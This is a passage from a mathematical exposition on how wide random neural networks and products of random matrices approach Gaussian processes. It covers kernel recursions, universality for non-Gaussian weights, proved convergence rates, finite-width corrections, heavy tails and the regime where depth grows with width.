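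If the pairing stays the same from one matrix to the next, the two pairs can pass through any two units of the hidden layer between them, which gives n² choices. If the paths change partners, all four must pass through a single unit, which gives n choices. Dividing by n² for the scaling of the weights leaves a factor 1 when the partners stay together and 1/n when they change. Of the 27 combinations, 3 have no change, 12 have one and 12 have two, so

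E[X⁴] = 3 + 12/n + 12/n².

At width 100, this is 3 + 0.12 + 0.0012. The 3 is the Gaussian value, and it comes only from the combinations that keep the same pairing throughout. A product of L factors has L − 1 hidden layers, each with one way to keep the pairing and two ways to change it, so the fourth moment is 3(1 + 2/n)^(L−1), which agrees with the induction. At width 1 there is only one path, and for three factors the formula gives 27, the fourth moment of a product of three standard Gaussians.

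Hanin and Nica extend this count to higher moments by treating the k pairs of paths in a 2k-th moment as k walks, each passing through a random unit in every hidden layer. In each layer, at least two walks share a unit with probability about k(k − 1)/(2n). Each collision typically multiplies the contribution by 3, because four paths can be paired in three ways. To first order, every hidden layer therefore multiplies the moment by 1 + k(k − 1)/n. For Gaussian weights and three factors of width 100, the exact sixth moment is 12.5 per cent above the Gaussian value, about twice the excess for two factors.

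### One width at a time, or all together

The proof for three or more matrices is shorter if we let the hidden widths go to infinity one after another. In a product W_3 W_2 W_1 with hidden widths n_1 and n_2 and weights scaled accordingly, we first send n_1 to infinity with n_2 fixed. The chosen columns of W_2 W_1 then have a fixed number of entries, so the theorem for two matrices applies to all the entries jointly, and they become independent standard Gaussians in the limit. Multiplying by W_3 gives a product of two independent matrices, and the same theorem applies as n_2 goes to infinity. Lee and colleagues use this argument in their main text for networks with activation functions.

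This proof covers networks in which each hidden layer is much wider than the next. It does not cover equal widths, because it does not rule out errors that vanish in the successive limit but persist when the widths grow together. For example, n_2/(n_1 + n_2) tends to zero when n_1 goes to infinity first, but it is 1/2 whenever the widths are equal. Hanin calls the successive limit somewhat unnatural and a poor starting point for studying finite widths.

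For products of Gaussian matrices, the exact formula shows that the excess kurtosis contains no such error. With unequal widths it is

3[(1 + 2/n_1)(1 + 2/n_2) − 1],

which tends to zero however n_1 and n_2 grow, as long as both go to infinity. But the successive limit does give a misleading picture of finite networks. With n_1 infinite and n_2 = 100, the excess kurtosis is 0.06. With both widths equal to 100, it is 0.12, because the first hidden layer contributes as much as the second.

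The other proofs let the widths grow at the same time. Matthews and colleagues first required particular growth rates, but a later version of their paper removed this requirement, so one layer may have width n and the next n² or n³. They also simulated random ReLU networks with widths that were equal, increased from layer to layer, or decreased, and all three kinds approached the predicted Gaussian process.

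For matrix products with a fixed number of factors, the proofs cover the following cases:

| Proof | How the widths grow | Weights | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem for two matrices, applied repeatedly | One after another | Mean zero, finite variance | In distribution |
| Induction on the Gram matrix | Together, at any rates | Gaussian, except in W_1 | In total variation |
| Theorem for exchangeable terms, as in Matthews and colleagues | Together, at any rates | Gaussian | In distribution |
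| Pairing of paths | Together, at any rates | Mean zero, all moments finite | Of every fixed moment, and so in distribution |

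## Does the limit survive activation functions and non-Gaussian weights?

The limit stays Gaussian with activation functions or non-Gaussian weights, but activation functions change its covariance. In a pure matrix product, the outputs for two orthogonal inputs become independent as the width grows, but with ReLU they stay correlated. Non-Gaussian weights affect the limit only if they are in the first matrix, where they can change the covariance.

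### The kernel recursion

Take a network that multiplies an input x by W_1, applies an activation function φ to every unit's sum, multiplies by W_2, and so on up to W_L. The entries of W_1 have variance 1, as before. The later matrices have entries of variance C/n, where the constant C can compensate for the way φ shrinks or stretches the signal. Write z_k(x) for the sum that unit k of layer m computes for the input x, before φ. The Gram matrix of the layer now contains the inner products of what the layer passes on, after φ:

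G_m(x, y) = C [φ(z_1(x)) φ(z_1(y)) + ... + φ(z_n(x)) φ(z_n(y))]/n.

Suppose W_2, ..., W_L have Gaussian weights. Once we fix G_m, the next Gram matrix is an average of n independent terms, as in the induction for matrix products. The only difference is its mean, which is C E[φ(u)φ(v)] instead of G_m(x, y). Here u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the variances and covariance that G_m gives for x and y.

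This mean depends continuously on G_m, so a small error in one layer's Gram matrix causes only a small error in the next, and over a fixed number of layers the errors still vanish. Writing K_m for the limiting covariance of the sums in layer m, we get

K_1(x, y) = x·y and K_(m+1)(x, y) = C E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where u and v now have the variances and covariance given by K_m. If φ(u) = u and C = 1, the covariance never changes, which is the earlier result for matrix products. Biases of variance B add B at every layer.

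In the limit, each output of the network is a Gaussian process with covariance function, or kernel, K_L, and different outputs are independent. For each pair of inputs, the recursion uses only two variances and a covariance. As Lee and colleagues point out, one can therefore compute the kernel of an infinitely wide network without drawing any random weights.

The induction relies on a law of large numbers for units that are not independent. Hanin proves it for the layer average of any function f of the units' sums that grows no faster than a polynomial. Two units in a layer depend on each other only through the Gram matrix of the previous layer, so the covariance between their values of f is the variance of the expected value of f given that Gram matrix. As the Gram matrix converges to a constant, this variance goes to zero, so the layer average also converges to a constant.

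### One ReLU layer and two orthogonal inputs

Let x and y be orthogonal inputs of length 1, and let W_1 be Gaussian. The first-layer sums u and v for these inputs are then independent standard Gaussians. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so E[φ(u)²] = 1/2, and C = 2 keeps the variance at 1. The average of φ(u) is 1/√(2π), which gives

K_2(x, y) = 2 E[φ(u)] E[φ(v)] = 2/(2π) = 1/π, or about 0.32.

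The two outputs of a unit in the next layer therefore have correlation 0.32, although the inputs are orthogonal. This happens because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the vectors leaving the layer have only nonnegative components and their inner products tend to be positive. With an odd function such as tanh, E[φ(u)] is zero and the outputs for orthogonal inputs become independent, as in a matrix product.

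For later layers, Lee and colleagues give a closed formula. If the sums for two inputs have variance 1 and correlation cos θ, then with C = 2 and no biases the next layer's correlation is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

Each layer makes the outputs for different inputs more alike. For two orthogonal inputs, the correlation between outputs is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

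ReLU also makes the random variance V fluctuate more at finite width. With one hidden layer and an input of length 1, V is 2/n times the sum of φ(z_k)². Its variance is 5/n, compared with 2/n for a product of two Gaussian matrices. The excess kurtosis of an output is three times the variance of V, so it therefore rises from 6/n to 15/n.

### What the successive proofs assumed

Neal's argument for one hidden layer is the vector central limit theorem, so the hidden units only need outputs of finite variance. Deeper networks need a stronger condition, because the distribution that enters φ is not Gaussian at finite width. For example, if φ(u) = e^u and the weights are Gaussian, the outputs of a single hidden layer have finite variance and the theorem applies. With two hidden layers, the sums in the second are Gaussian with a random variance V, and the variance of the output involves the average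 of e^(2V). V is an average of exponentials of Gaussians, and its tails are so heavy that the average of e^(2V) is infinite at every finite width.

Lee and colleagues avoided this issue by taking the widths to infinity one at a time, so that every layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. They assumed that φ and the weights satisfy whatever conditions the central limit theorem requires.

Matthews and colleagues let the widths grow together and assumed Gaussian weights and a continuous φ that satisfies |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid satisfy this bound, but the exponential does not. Their central limit theorem requires the terms to be exchangeable, not independent. By de Finetti's theorem, the terms of an infinite exchangeable sequence are independent and identically distributed given some random quantity, which here is the output of the hidden layer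 before the one being summed. Most of the proof consists of checking the central limit theorem's condition on E[Y_1² Y_2²] layer by layer. The condition holds because any two units converge to independent Gaussians and the linear bound on φ ensures that rare large values do not stop the moments from converging.

Hanin proved the limit without assuming Gaussian weights, for any activation function φ whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial, such as φ(u) = u². He also proved that the network converges as a random continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, which covers quantities such as the maximum output over the set. Matthews and colleagues proved convergence for countably many inputs, which is not enough for statements about continuity or maxima.

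| Proof | How the hidden widths grow | Weights | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neal | One hidden layer | Mean zero, finite variance | Outputs of finite variance |
| Lee and colleagues | One after another | As the central limit theorem requires | As the central limit theorem requires |
| Matthews and colleagues | Together | Gaussian | Continuous, at most linear growth |
| Hanin | Together | Mean zero, all moments finite | Derivative of at most polynomial growth |

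Even Hanin's theorem requires Gaussian biases. An output is the sum of n small terms and one bias, and the central limit theorem applies only to the n small terms. If the bias has a fixed non-Gaussian distribution, the output is not Gaussian, however wide the network is.

### Why the first matrix is a special case

Each unit in the first layer sums one term per component of the input. If the input dimension is fixed, the number of terms does not grow with the width, so the sum is Gaussian only if the weights in W_1 are. If they are not, the network's outputs still become Gaussian, because the later sums have n terms, but the first step of the kernel recursion averages φ(u)φ(v) over a non-Gaussian distribution.

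The effect can be large. Suppose the entries of W_1 are ±1 with equal probability, and the activation is ReLU with C = 2. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sums at a first-layer neuron are its two independent weights, w_1 and w_2. Both are positive with probability 1/4, so the correlation in the next layer is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The sums become (w_1 + w_2)/√2 and (w_1 − w_2)/√2, and one of them is always zero, so the correlation is 0. Gaussian weights give 0.32 for both pairs, because their distribution does not change under rotation.

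This does not happen in a pure matrix product, because with φ(u) = u the recursion involves only E[uv], which depends on the weight distribution only through its variance. With an activation function, the effect fades if the input has many components of similar size, because the first-layer sums are then nearly Gaussian. It does not fade for an input with a single nonzero component, whatever the input dimension.

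### Replacing the weights with Gaussian ones

The standard way to prove universality is to replace the weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, one or a few at a time, and show that the total change in the output's distribution is small. This is called the Lindeberg method.

A short argument bounds the effect of replacing a single weight w in a matrix product with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Let X be an entry of the product and F a smooth function with bounded derivatives. The weight enters X linearly, so X = A + wB, where A and B do not depend on w. We expand F(A + wB) in powers of w and take the average. The terms of order zero, one and two depend on w only through its mean and variance, so the replacement leaves them unchanged. The change in E[F(X)] is therefore at most of the order of the average of |wB|³.

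In a product of three matrices, X involves n weights of W_3, each contributing an amount wB of order 1/√n, so replacing them all changes E[F(X)] by at most a constant times n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n. Replacing the n weights of W_1 that affect X adds an error of the same order. W_2 has n² weights, but each contributes only about 1/n to X, so replacing them all changes E[F(X)] by at most order n² × n^(−3) = 1/n. The total change tends to zero as n grows, and the argument requires only finite third moments.

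An activation function complicates the middle step. Each weight in W_2 now enters X through φ, and the curvature of φ adds a third-order term to the expansion. This term is of order w³ times the weight leading out of the unit, which is of order n^(−2) in total. With n² weights to replace, the total error might not vanish.

Hanin avoids this by comparing the distributions of only a small, fixed number of units at each layer, instead of replacing all of a wide layer's weights at once. This is enough because the mean and variance of an average over a layer depend only on the distributions of one or two of its units. The argument proves convergence but gives no overall rate.

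Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026) give a more direct solution in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*. They first show that the textbook Lindeberg bound works poorly here. For an inner layer of width n followed by a layer of width N, its error is of order N³/√n, which vanishes only if n is much larger than N⁶. They then replace the weight matrices with Gaussian ones, starting from the output, so that all later matrices are already Gaussian when an earlier one is replaced. The problematic third-order term contains one of these later weights, and because they have mean zero, its leading part averages to zero. The remaining error is of order n^(−5/2) per weight, which adds up to order 1/√n over n² weights.

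### How fast general weights converge

Recent work measures the error mostly in Wasserstein distances. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance between a sample from one and a sample from the other, over all ways of pairing the samples. The 2-Wasserstein distance uses the root mean square instead of the average and is never smaller. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities of falling below the same threshold. A function is Lipschitz if its slope is bounded, as with ReLU and tanh.

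Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, do not require biases or any condition on the limiting covariance. Their rate is slow because the proof divides the exponent by 6 at every hidden layer. With three hidden layers the exponent is about −1/216, so making the network a million times wider lowers the bound by about 6 per cent. They attribute this loss to their method and presume that the best possible rate is n^(−1/2), where n is the width, although it may be unattainable without conditions on the covariance.

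*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves an error bound of order n^(−1/2) for Lipschitz activation functions at any fixed depth. The result requires Gaussian biases and many finite moments (20 for one hidden layer, doubling with each further layer). For several inputs at once, it also requires conditions on the covariance and on the average slope of φ. The constants are explicit but huge, including a factor of 7 × 2^20 (about seven million) with one hidden layer. The bound therefore shows how the error shrinks as width grows, but not how large it is at a practical width.

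Giovagnini and colleagues need the weights to have only finite third moments, but they also require a bounded, smooth φ and a Gaussian first matrix. Without biases, φ must have 3 derivatives for one hidden layer, 6 for two and 12 for three, doubling with each added layer. Gaussian biases smooth the distribution, so three derivatives are enough at any depth. They also make convergence in total variation possible for discrete weights such as random signs, because adding an independent Gaussian bias gives the output a density.

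For hidden layers of equal width n, the rates are:

| Result | Gaussian biases | Activation function | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanian and Ross | Not needed | Lipschitz | 1-Wasserstein | Nearly n^(−1/6) for one hidden layer, n^(−1/36) for two |
| Celli, one input | Needed | Lipschitz | Kolmogorov, 1-Wasserstein | n^(−1/2) |
| Giovagnini and colleagues, one input | Needed | Bounded, three bounded derivatives | Total variation, 1-Wasserstein | n^(−1/2) |
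| Giovagnini and colleagues, one input | Not needed | Bounded, more derivatives with depth | 2-Wasserstein | n^(−1/8) for two or more hidden layers |

The last rate follows from the theorem of Giovagnini and colleagues as stated, but their introduction gives a rate of about n^(−1/4). Of these results, only that of Balasubramanian and Ross applies directly to a pure matrix product, which has no biases and whose activation function is in effect φ(u) = u, which is unbounded. The best rates for Gaussian weights are faster, of order 1/n.

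Universality also extends to other architectures. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, the number of channels plays the role of width. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) proves that these networks converge to a Gaussian process if the weights are independent and have mean zero and enough finite moments. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) studies how fast a wider class of networks converges, including residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input.

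### Weights that depend on each other

Independence within a matrix is not essential either. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, in *Beyond IID Weights*, extend the exchangeable proof to matrices that satisfy four conditions, with W_1 still independent and Gaussian:

- Reordering the rows or the columns does not change the distribution of the matrix.
- The entries have mean zero and variance σ²/n, and are uncorrelated.
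- If the squares of some fixed coefficients add up to 1, the weighted sum of a row's entries with these coefficients has an eighth moment of order at most n^(−4), as with independent entries.
- The average product of two entries from one column and two from another approaches, relative to σ⁴/n², its value for independent entries.

Under these conditions the limit is the same Gaussian process as for independent weights of variance σ²/n. The fourth condition plays the same role as the condition on squares in the exchangeable theorem. For two entries w and w' in the same row, it requires the ratio of E[w²w'²] to E[w²]E[w'²] to tend to 1, which rules out a random scale shared by the whole row.

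The entries of a square orthogonal matrix drawn uniformly from all rotations and reflections are not independent, because each row has length exactly 1. But each row is uniform on the unit sphere, which gives a ratio of n/(n + 2), where n is the width, or 0.98 at width 100.

A low-rank matrix can be built as a product CP, where the r columns of C are an orthonormal basis of a random subspace and P has independent entries. For an n-by-n matrix, the ratio is 1 + 2(n − r)/(r(n + 2)). At width 100, this is 1.02 for rank 50 and 2.9 for rank 1. Nait Saada and colleagues prove the limit when the rank is proportional to the width. If the rank stays bounded as the width grows, the condition does not hold.

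For structured sparsity, they set all weights outside certain blocks to zero and then shuffle the rows and columns at random. Their simulations use about five diagonal blocks, whose size grows with the width, so the ratio tends to 1. If each row instead kept a fixed number b of nonzero weights, the ratio would tend to 1 − 1/b, and no central limit theorem would apply because each unit would sum only b terms.

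Nait Saada and colleagues drew 10,000 random tanh networks of each kind, seven layers deep, and plotted the sums of a unit in the fifth layer. At width 30 the histograms already matched the predicted Gaussian closely. With orthogonal weights, the joint distribution for two inputs agreed well with the limit even at width 3. These comparisons are visual, so they do not establish a rate of convergence.

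Other forms of dependence change the limit. *Deep neural networks with dependent weights* (2022) gives all the weights leading out of a unit a shared random scale, and the limit can then be a mixture of Gaussian processes.

### Products of orthogonal matrices

The product of independent, uniformly distributed orthogonal matrices is also a uniformly distributed orthogonal matrix. Multiplying it by √n gives its entries variance 1, which matches the scaling used so far. Any fixed, finite set of entries then converges to independent standard Gaussians as n grows, and the error does not depend on the number of factors. For example, the excess kurtosis of an entry is −6/(n + 2) for any number of factors.

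At width 100, the excess kurtosis of an entry is 0.06 for two Gaussian factors and 18 for a hundred, while for orthogonal factors it is −0.06 in both cases. Unlike a Gaussian matrix, an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of a vector exactly, so V is constant.

An activation function destroys this exact invariance. After ReLU, the length of the vector depends on which units are on, and the next orthogonal matrix preserves this random length. With C = 2, a ReLU layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 3/(n + 2) if the matrix before it is orthogonal, or 5/n if it is Gaussian. So orthogonal weights remove about two fifths of the variance per layer, and the rest still accumulates with depth.

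## How large is the error at a given width?

With Gaussian weights, the error comes entirely from fluctuations in the random variance V, which grow with each hidden layer and shrink as the width increases.

### The excess kurtosis of one entry

For an entry of a matrix product, the induction on the Gram matrix gave an excess kurtosis of

3[(1 + 2/n)^(L−1) − 1].

A ReLU network with one input of length 1, no biases and C = 2 has a similar formula. For any positive number c, ReLU satisfies φ(cu) = cφ(u). Given the value of V in one layer, the sums in that layer are √V times independent standard Gaussians g_1, ..., g_n. The next value of V is therefore the old one times the average of the n numbers 2φ(g_k)². Each of these has mean 1. Half of the g_k are positive and a standard Gaussian has fourth moment 3, so the mean square is 4 × 3/2 = 6 and the variance is 5. Every hidden layer thus multiplies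 E[V²] by 1 + 5/n instead of 1 + 2/n, and the excess kurtosis of an output is

3[(1 + 5/n)^(L−1) − 1].

| Hidden layers (L − 1) | Matrix product, n = 100 | Matrix product, n = 1,000 | ReLU, n = 100 | ReLU, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.65 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.061 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 5.0 | 0.31 |
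| 50 | 5.1 | 0.32 | 31 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.66 | 392 | 1.9 |

The error depends mostly on the ratio of depth to width. A matrix product has an excess kurtosis of 0.66 with either 10 hidden layers of width 100 or 100 hidden layers of width 1,000. When the ratio is small, the excess kurtosis is about 6(L − 1)/n for a matrix product and 15(L − 1)/n for a ReLU network. Keeping it below 0.1 therefore requires a width of about 60 times the number of hidden layers for a matrix product and about 150 times for a ReLU network.

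At larger ratios of depth to width, the growth is exponential. For 50 hidden layers of width 100, 6(L − 1)/n gives 3, but the correct value is 5.1. A later section covers this regime.

### Several inputs and outputs

Nica and Ortmann calculated the fourth cumulants of a matrix product exactly for any number of inputs and outputs. They used a recursion for the covariances of the Gram matrix, but the path count for three matrices gives the same answer.

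As in that count, each step from one matrix to the next contributes a factor of 1 if the four paths keep the same pairing, and 1/n if they switch to either of the other two. Each of the four chosen entries now has one path, and paired paths must start in the same column of W_1 and end in the same row of W_L. The fourth moment is therefore a sum over all combinations of a starting pairing that the columns allow and an ending pairing that the rows allow. Each combination contributes the total weight of all sequences of pairings that lead from the first to the second.

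Write 1 + w/n for the total weight of ending with the pairing we started with, and v/n for that of ending with one particular other pairing. Each hidden layer multiplies the sum of all three weights by 1 + 2/n, and it multiplies the difference between 1 + w/n and v/n by 1 − 1/n. Solving for v and w gives the coefficients of Nica and Ortmann:

v = (n/3)[(1 + 2/n)^(L−1) − (1 − 1/n)^(L−1)]

w = (n/3)[(1 + 2/n)^(L−1) + 2(1 − 1/n)^(L−1) − 3].

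When the depth-to-width ratio is small, v is close to L − 1, because a single switch can happen in any of the L − 1 hidden layers. Returning to the original pairing takes at least two switches, so w is only about (L − 1)(L − 2)/n.

The fourth cumulant subtracts the Gaussian value, which is 1 for every pairing that both the rows and the columns allow. At width 100, this leaves:

| Chosen entries | Fourth cumulant | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 11 |
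|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry, taken four times | (6v + 3w)/n | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Two entries in one row or column, each taken twice | (2v + w)/n | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.22 |
| Four corners of a rectangle | v/n | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| Two entries in different rows and columns, each taken twice | w/n | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0093 |

At small ratios, v accounts for nearly all the dependence between entries that share a row or a column. The dependence between entries that share neither comes from the coefficient w alone. This dependence is negligible at small depths and grows with the square of the depth. With 51 factors of width 100, the squares of two such entries have covariance 0.30.

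In a network, the columns correspond to orthogonal inputs. For two inputs of length 1 with correlation ρ, the covariance between the square of one output for the first input and the square of a different output for the second is (2ρ²v + w)/n. With eight hidden layers of width 32, this covariance is 0.06 for orthogonal inputs, 0.20 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.62 for identical inputs.

Nica and Ortmann compared these formulas with simulations of linear networks of width 32, with up to 32 hidden layers. They also tested a first-order approximation, which sets v = L − 1 and w = 0. It predicts no dependence between different outputs for two orthogonal inputs, but the simulations clearly show some at eight hidden layers. At 32 hidden layers, the exact formula gives a covariance of 6.0 between the squares of two outputs for the same input, while the approximation gives 2.

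No exact formula is known for ReLU networks with several inputs, so Nica and Ortmann computed the first-order values numerically and tested them at width 64. These values are accurate when the ratio of depth to width is small, but too low once the ratio is of order one. For a single input, the exact covariance of the squares of two outputs after 32 hidden layers is 10.1, while the first-order value is 2.5.

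### Correcting the Gaussian density

Excess kurtosis describes only one moment. To approximate the whole distribution of an entry, we can expand its density in the fluctuation of V. Write p_v(x) for the Gaussian density with mean zero and variance v, and let V = 1 + Δ. Increasing the variance of a Gaussian spreads its density out according to the heat equation, so the derivative of p_v with respect to v is half its second derivative with respect to x. Expanding around v = 1 gives

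p_V = p_1 + (Δ/2) p_1″ + (Δ²/8) p_1⁗ + ...

The density of the entry is the average of this over Δ. The first-order term disappears because Δ has mean zero. The fourth derivative of p_1 is p_1 times the polynomial x⁴ − 6x² + 3, the fourth Hermite polynomial. Writing κ for the excess kurtosis, we have E[Δ²] = κ/3, and the density is approximately

p_1(x) [1 + (κ/24)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)].

Nica and Ortmann call this a para-Gaussian density. The correction is of order 1/n at fixed depth, and the next terms involve the averages of Δ³ and Δ⁴, both of order 1/n². They accordingly prove that, for any fixed number of inputs and outputs, the total variation distance from the true output distribution is of order 1/n for the Gaussian and 1/n² for the para-Gaussian. Their proof expands the average of an arbitrary bounded function of the outputs. All the derivatives act on the Gaussian density, so the function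 need not be smooth, and the error depends on the function only through its maximum absolute value. With several inputs, the Gram matrix replaces V.

The correction raises the density within 0.74 standard deviations of zero and beyond 2.33, and lowers it in between. Integrating its absolute value and halving the result gives the leading term of the total variation distance between an entry and a Gaussian, which is about 0.058κ. This comes to

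- 0.35(L − 1)/n for an entry of a matrix product, and
- 0.88(L − 1)/n for an output of a ReLU network with one input.

For a product of two factors of width 100, the distance is about 0.0035. Someone who sees one number and has to guess whether it is an entry of the product or a Gaussian draw would be right 50.2 per cent of the time at best. For a ReLU network with ten hidden layers of width 1,000, the distance is about 0.009. In a matrix product, the distance is 0.35(L − 1)/n for a single entry and 0.62(L − 1)/n for two entries in the same row or column considered together.

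Nica and Ortmann also simulated single outputs of ReLU networks of width 100, with about 17 million samples at each depth. After two, four and eight hidden layers, the excess kurtosis κ is 0.31, 0.65 and 1.4, and the estimate 0.058κ gives distances from a Gaussian of roughly 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. The para-Gaussian density fits the simulated histograms better than the Gaussian does.

### Proved rates

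*Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) proves the 1/n rate for one input and one output, with nearly every activation function in use. It also proves a matching lower bound, so the plain Gaussian approximation cannot have a better rate.

The total variation distance between an entry and a standard Gaussian is at least of order 1/n, which follows from comparing their averages of cos X. The average is e^(−1/2) for a standard Gaussian, and for an entry with random variance V of mean 1, it is the average of e^(−V/2). Because the exponential function is convex, the entry's average is larger, by about e^(−1/2)/8 times the variance of V. This difference is of order 1/n, and the total variation distance is at least half of it because the cosine lies between −1 and 1.

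For several inputs, Favaro and colleagues proved only a rate of n^(−1/2), in a weaker distance that compares the probabilities of convex sets. They conjectured that the true rate is 1/n. Celli and Peccati proved this in total variation, for any fixed set of inputs whose limiting covariance matrices are invertible. If the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, the matrices are invertible whenever the inputs are distinct and the network has biases, or no two inputs are proportional and it has none.

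If the limiting covariance matrix is not invertible, the limiting Gaussian lies in a lower-dimensional subspace. Favaro and colleagues point out that the output of a finite network might lie outside this subspace with probability 1, and the total variation distance would then be 1 at every width. In Balasubramanian and Ross's survey of known rates, every 1/n result for several inputs assumes that the limiting covariance matrix is invertible. Different columns of a matrix product satisfy this condition because their limiting covariance matrix is the identity.

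The rates are slower for the network as a random function on a whole ball of inputs. Favaro and colleagues prove an upper bound of order n^(−1/8) in 2-Wasserstein distance for smooth activation functions, but no matching lower bound.

The leading-term estimates are more useful than these theorems for judging a particular width, because the theorems do not give practical constants. Celli's explicit bounds for general weights improve to order √((L − 1)/n) when the weights are Gaussian and the activation is the identity or ReLU. For a matrix product with one hidden layer of width 100, that square root is 0.1, while the leading term of the actual distance is 0.0035.

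Adding more Hermite terms improves the rate further. These terms form an Edgeworth expansion, the classical series of corrections to the central limit theorem. Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, proves that for every m, a long enough expansion has a total variation error of order n^(−m). If the expansion starts from a Gaussian with the network's actual covariance, the error cannot shrink faster than this.

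That condition holds in a matrix product, whose covariance is the same at every width. In a ReLU network with several inputs, the covariance differs from its limit by order 1/n from the second hidden layer on. Nica and Ortmann start from the actual covariance, while Celli starts from the limiting one and corrects for the difference with a second-order Hermite term.

Celli also extends the upper bound to networks in which only the last matrix and the biases are Gaussian, provided the other weights have finite moments of all orders and the activation function is Lipschitz. For these networks, the error of the plain Gaussian is therefore of order 1/n, which is smaller than the n^(−1/2) bound for general weights.

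### The far tails

A small total variation distance says little about very rare events. If the distance is 0.0035, an event with a Gaussian probability of one in a million could in principle have an actual probability of 0.0035, which is 3,500 times as large. The true discrepancy is much smaller than that, but it grows without limit further out. For two Gaussian factors of width 100, the exact distribution gives the following densities, relative to the Gaussian density at the same point:

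| Standard deviations from zero | Exact density | Para-Gaussian density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 8 | about 250 | 10 |

A Gaussian variable lies more than five standard deviations from zero with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the entry does so about three times as often. The relative error in this probability is about 200 per cent, but the absolute error is only about one in a million, which adds little to a total variation distance of 0.0035.

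The tails are heavy because V has no upper limit. In the rare draws where V is 4, a value of 6 is only three standard deviations from zero. To find the most likely way for an entry to exceed a huge value x, we can weigh the improbability of a large V against that of a large Gaussian draw. Far beyond √n standard deviations, the tail probability turns out to decay roughly like

exp(−(Ln/2)(x²/n)^(1/L)).

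For two factors the exponent is −√n|x|, which gives the exponential decay found earlier. For three factors its magnitude grows only like |x|^(2/3), so the tails are even heavier, although all moments remain finite.

The para-Gaussian density cannot reproduce such tails, because a Gaussian density times a polynomial still decays almost as fast as a Gaussian. This is true for any finite number of Hermite terms, so adding terms can only widen the range over which the approximation holds.

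Closer to zero, the error can have the opposite sign. Nica and Ortmann simulated the joint density of one output for two correlated inputs, in a linear network with four hidden layers of width 32. The para-Gaussian density fitted well in the centre but was too high at the edge of the simulated range. The same happens for a single input. Three standard deviations from zero, the para-Gaussian density is 2.0 times the Gaussian density, while the true density is about 1.6 times the Gaussian density. Beyond about four standard deviations, the true density is larger than the para-Gaussian density.

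At greater depth, the para-Gaussian density also fails near the centre. The polynomial x⁴ − 6x² + 3 has its minimum, −6, at x = ±√3, so the density is negative there once the excess kurtosis exceeds 4. At width 100, the excess kurtosis first exceeds 4 at 43 hidden layers in a matrix product and at 18 in a ReLU network.

Higher-order terms can increase the error at small widths. Celli compared several expansions with simulated ReLU networks with one hidden layer. At small widths, the corrections up to sixth order mostly fit better than the Gaussian, but adding the eighth-order term made the fit poor. At very large widths, the longest expansion was generally the best. Celli attributes the poor fit to the strong oscillations of high-order Hermite polynomials. But the eighth-order coefficient used here is larger than Celli's general formula gives, so the problem may be smaller than it appears.

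For a single entry, the expansion is unnecessary. Given V, the probability that the entry exceeds x is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds x/√V. Averaging this over the exact distribution of V gives the exact tail probability at any width and depth, for a matrix product and for a ReLU network with one input.

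## What happens when depth grows in proportion to width?

If the number of factors L grows in proportion to the width n, the random variance V no longer converges to a constant. With Gaussian weights, V converges to a log-normal variable (one whose logarithm is Gaussian), and an entry of the product converges to a Gaussian mixture. The corrections in the previous section assume a small ratio of depth to width, so they no longer apply.

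### A central limit theorem for log V

The induction on the Gram matrix showed that, with Gaussian weights, V is a product of L − 1 independent factors, one per hidden layer. Each factor is a chi-squared variable (a sum of n squared standard Gaussians) divided by n.

The (natural) logarithm of V is therefore a sum of L − 1 independent terms with the same distribution, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to it. To find the mean and variance of one term, write the factor as 1 + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 2/n. Since log(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, the term has mean about −1/n and variance about 2/n. Adding up the layers gives

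log V ≈ N(−b/2, b), with b = 2(L − 1)/n, or about 2L/n.

An entry is therefore approximately a standard Gaussian times the square root of an independent log-normal variable.

If Y is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the average of e^Y is e^(m + s²/2). The average of V is exactly 1, so if log V is Gaussian, its mean must be minus half its variance.

The approximation is accurate even at moderate sizes. For 100 hidden layers of width 100, the probability that log V falls below any given threshold differs by at most about 0.002 from the probability under N(−1, 2).

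### Depth equal to width

When L = n, b is 2. V has mean 1, but its median is e^(−1), or about 0.37, and it exceeds 1 in 24 per cent of draws. The excess kurtosis of an entry is 3(e^b − 1), or about 19. An entry lies more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 260 draws, compared with once in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. The entry's density at zero is 2.1 times the Gaussian density, because V is usually small.

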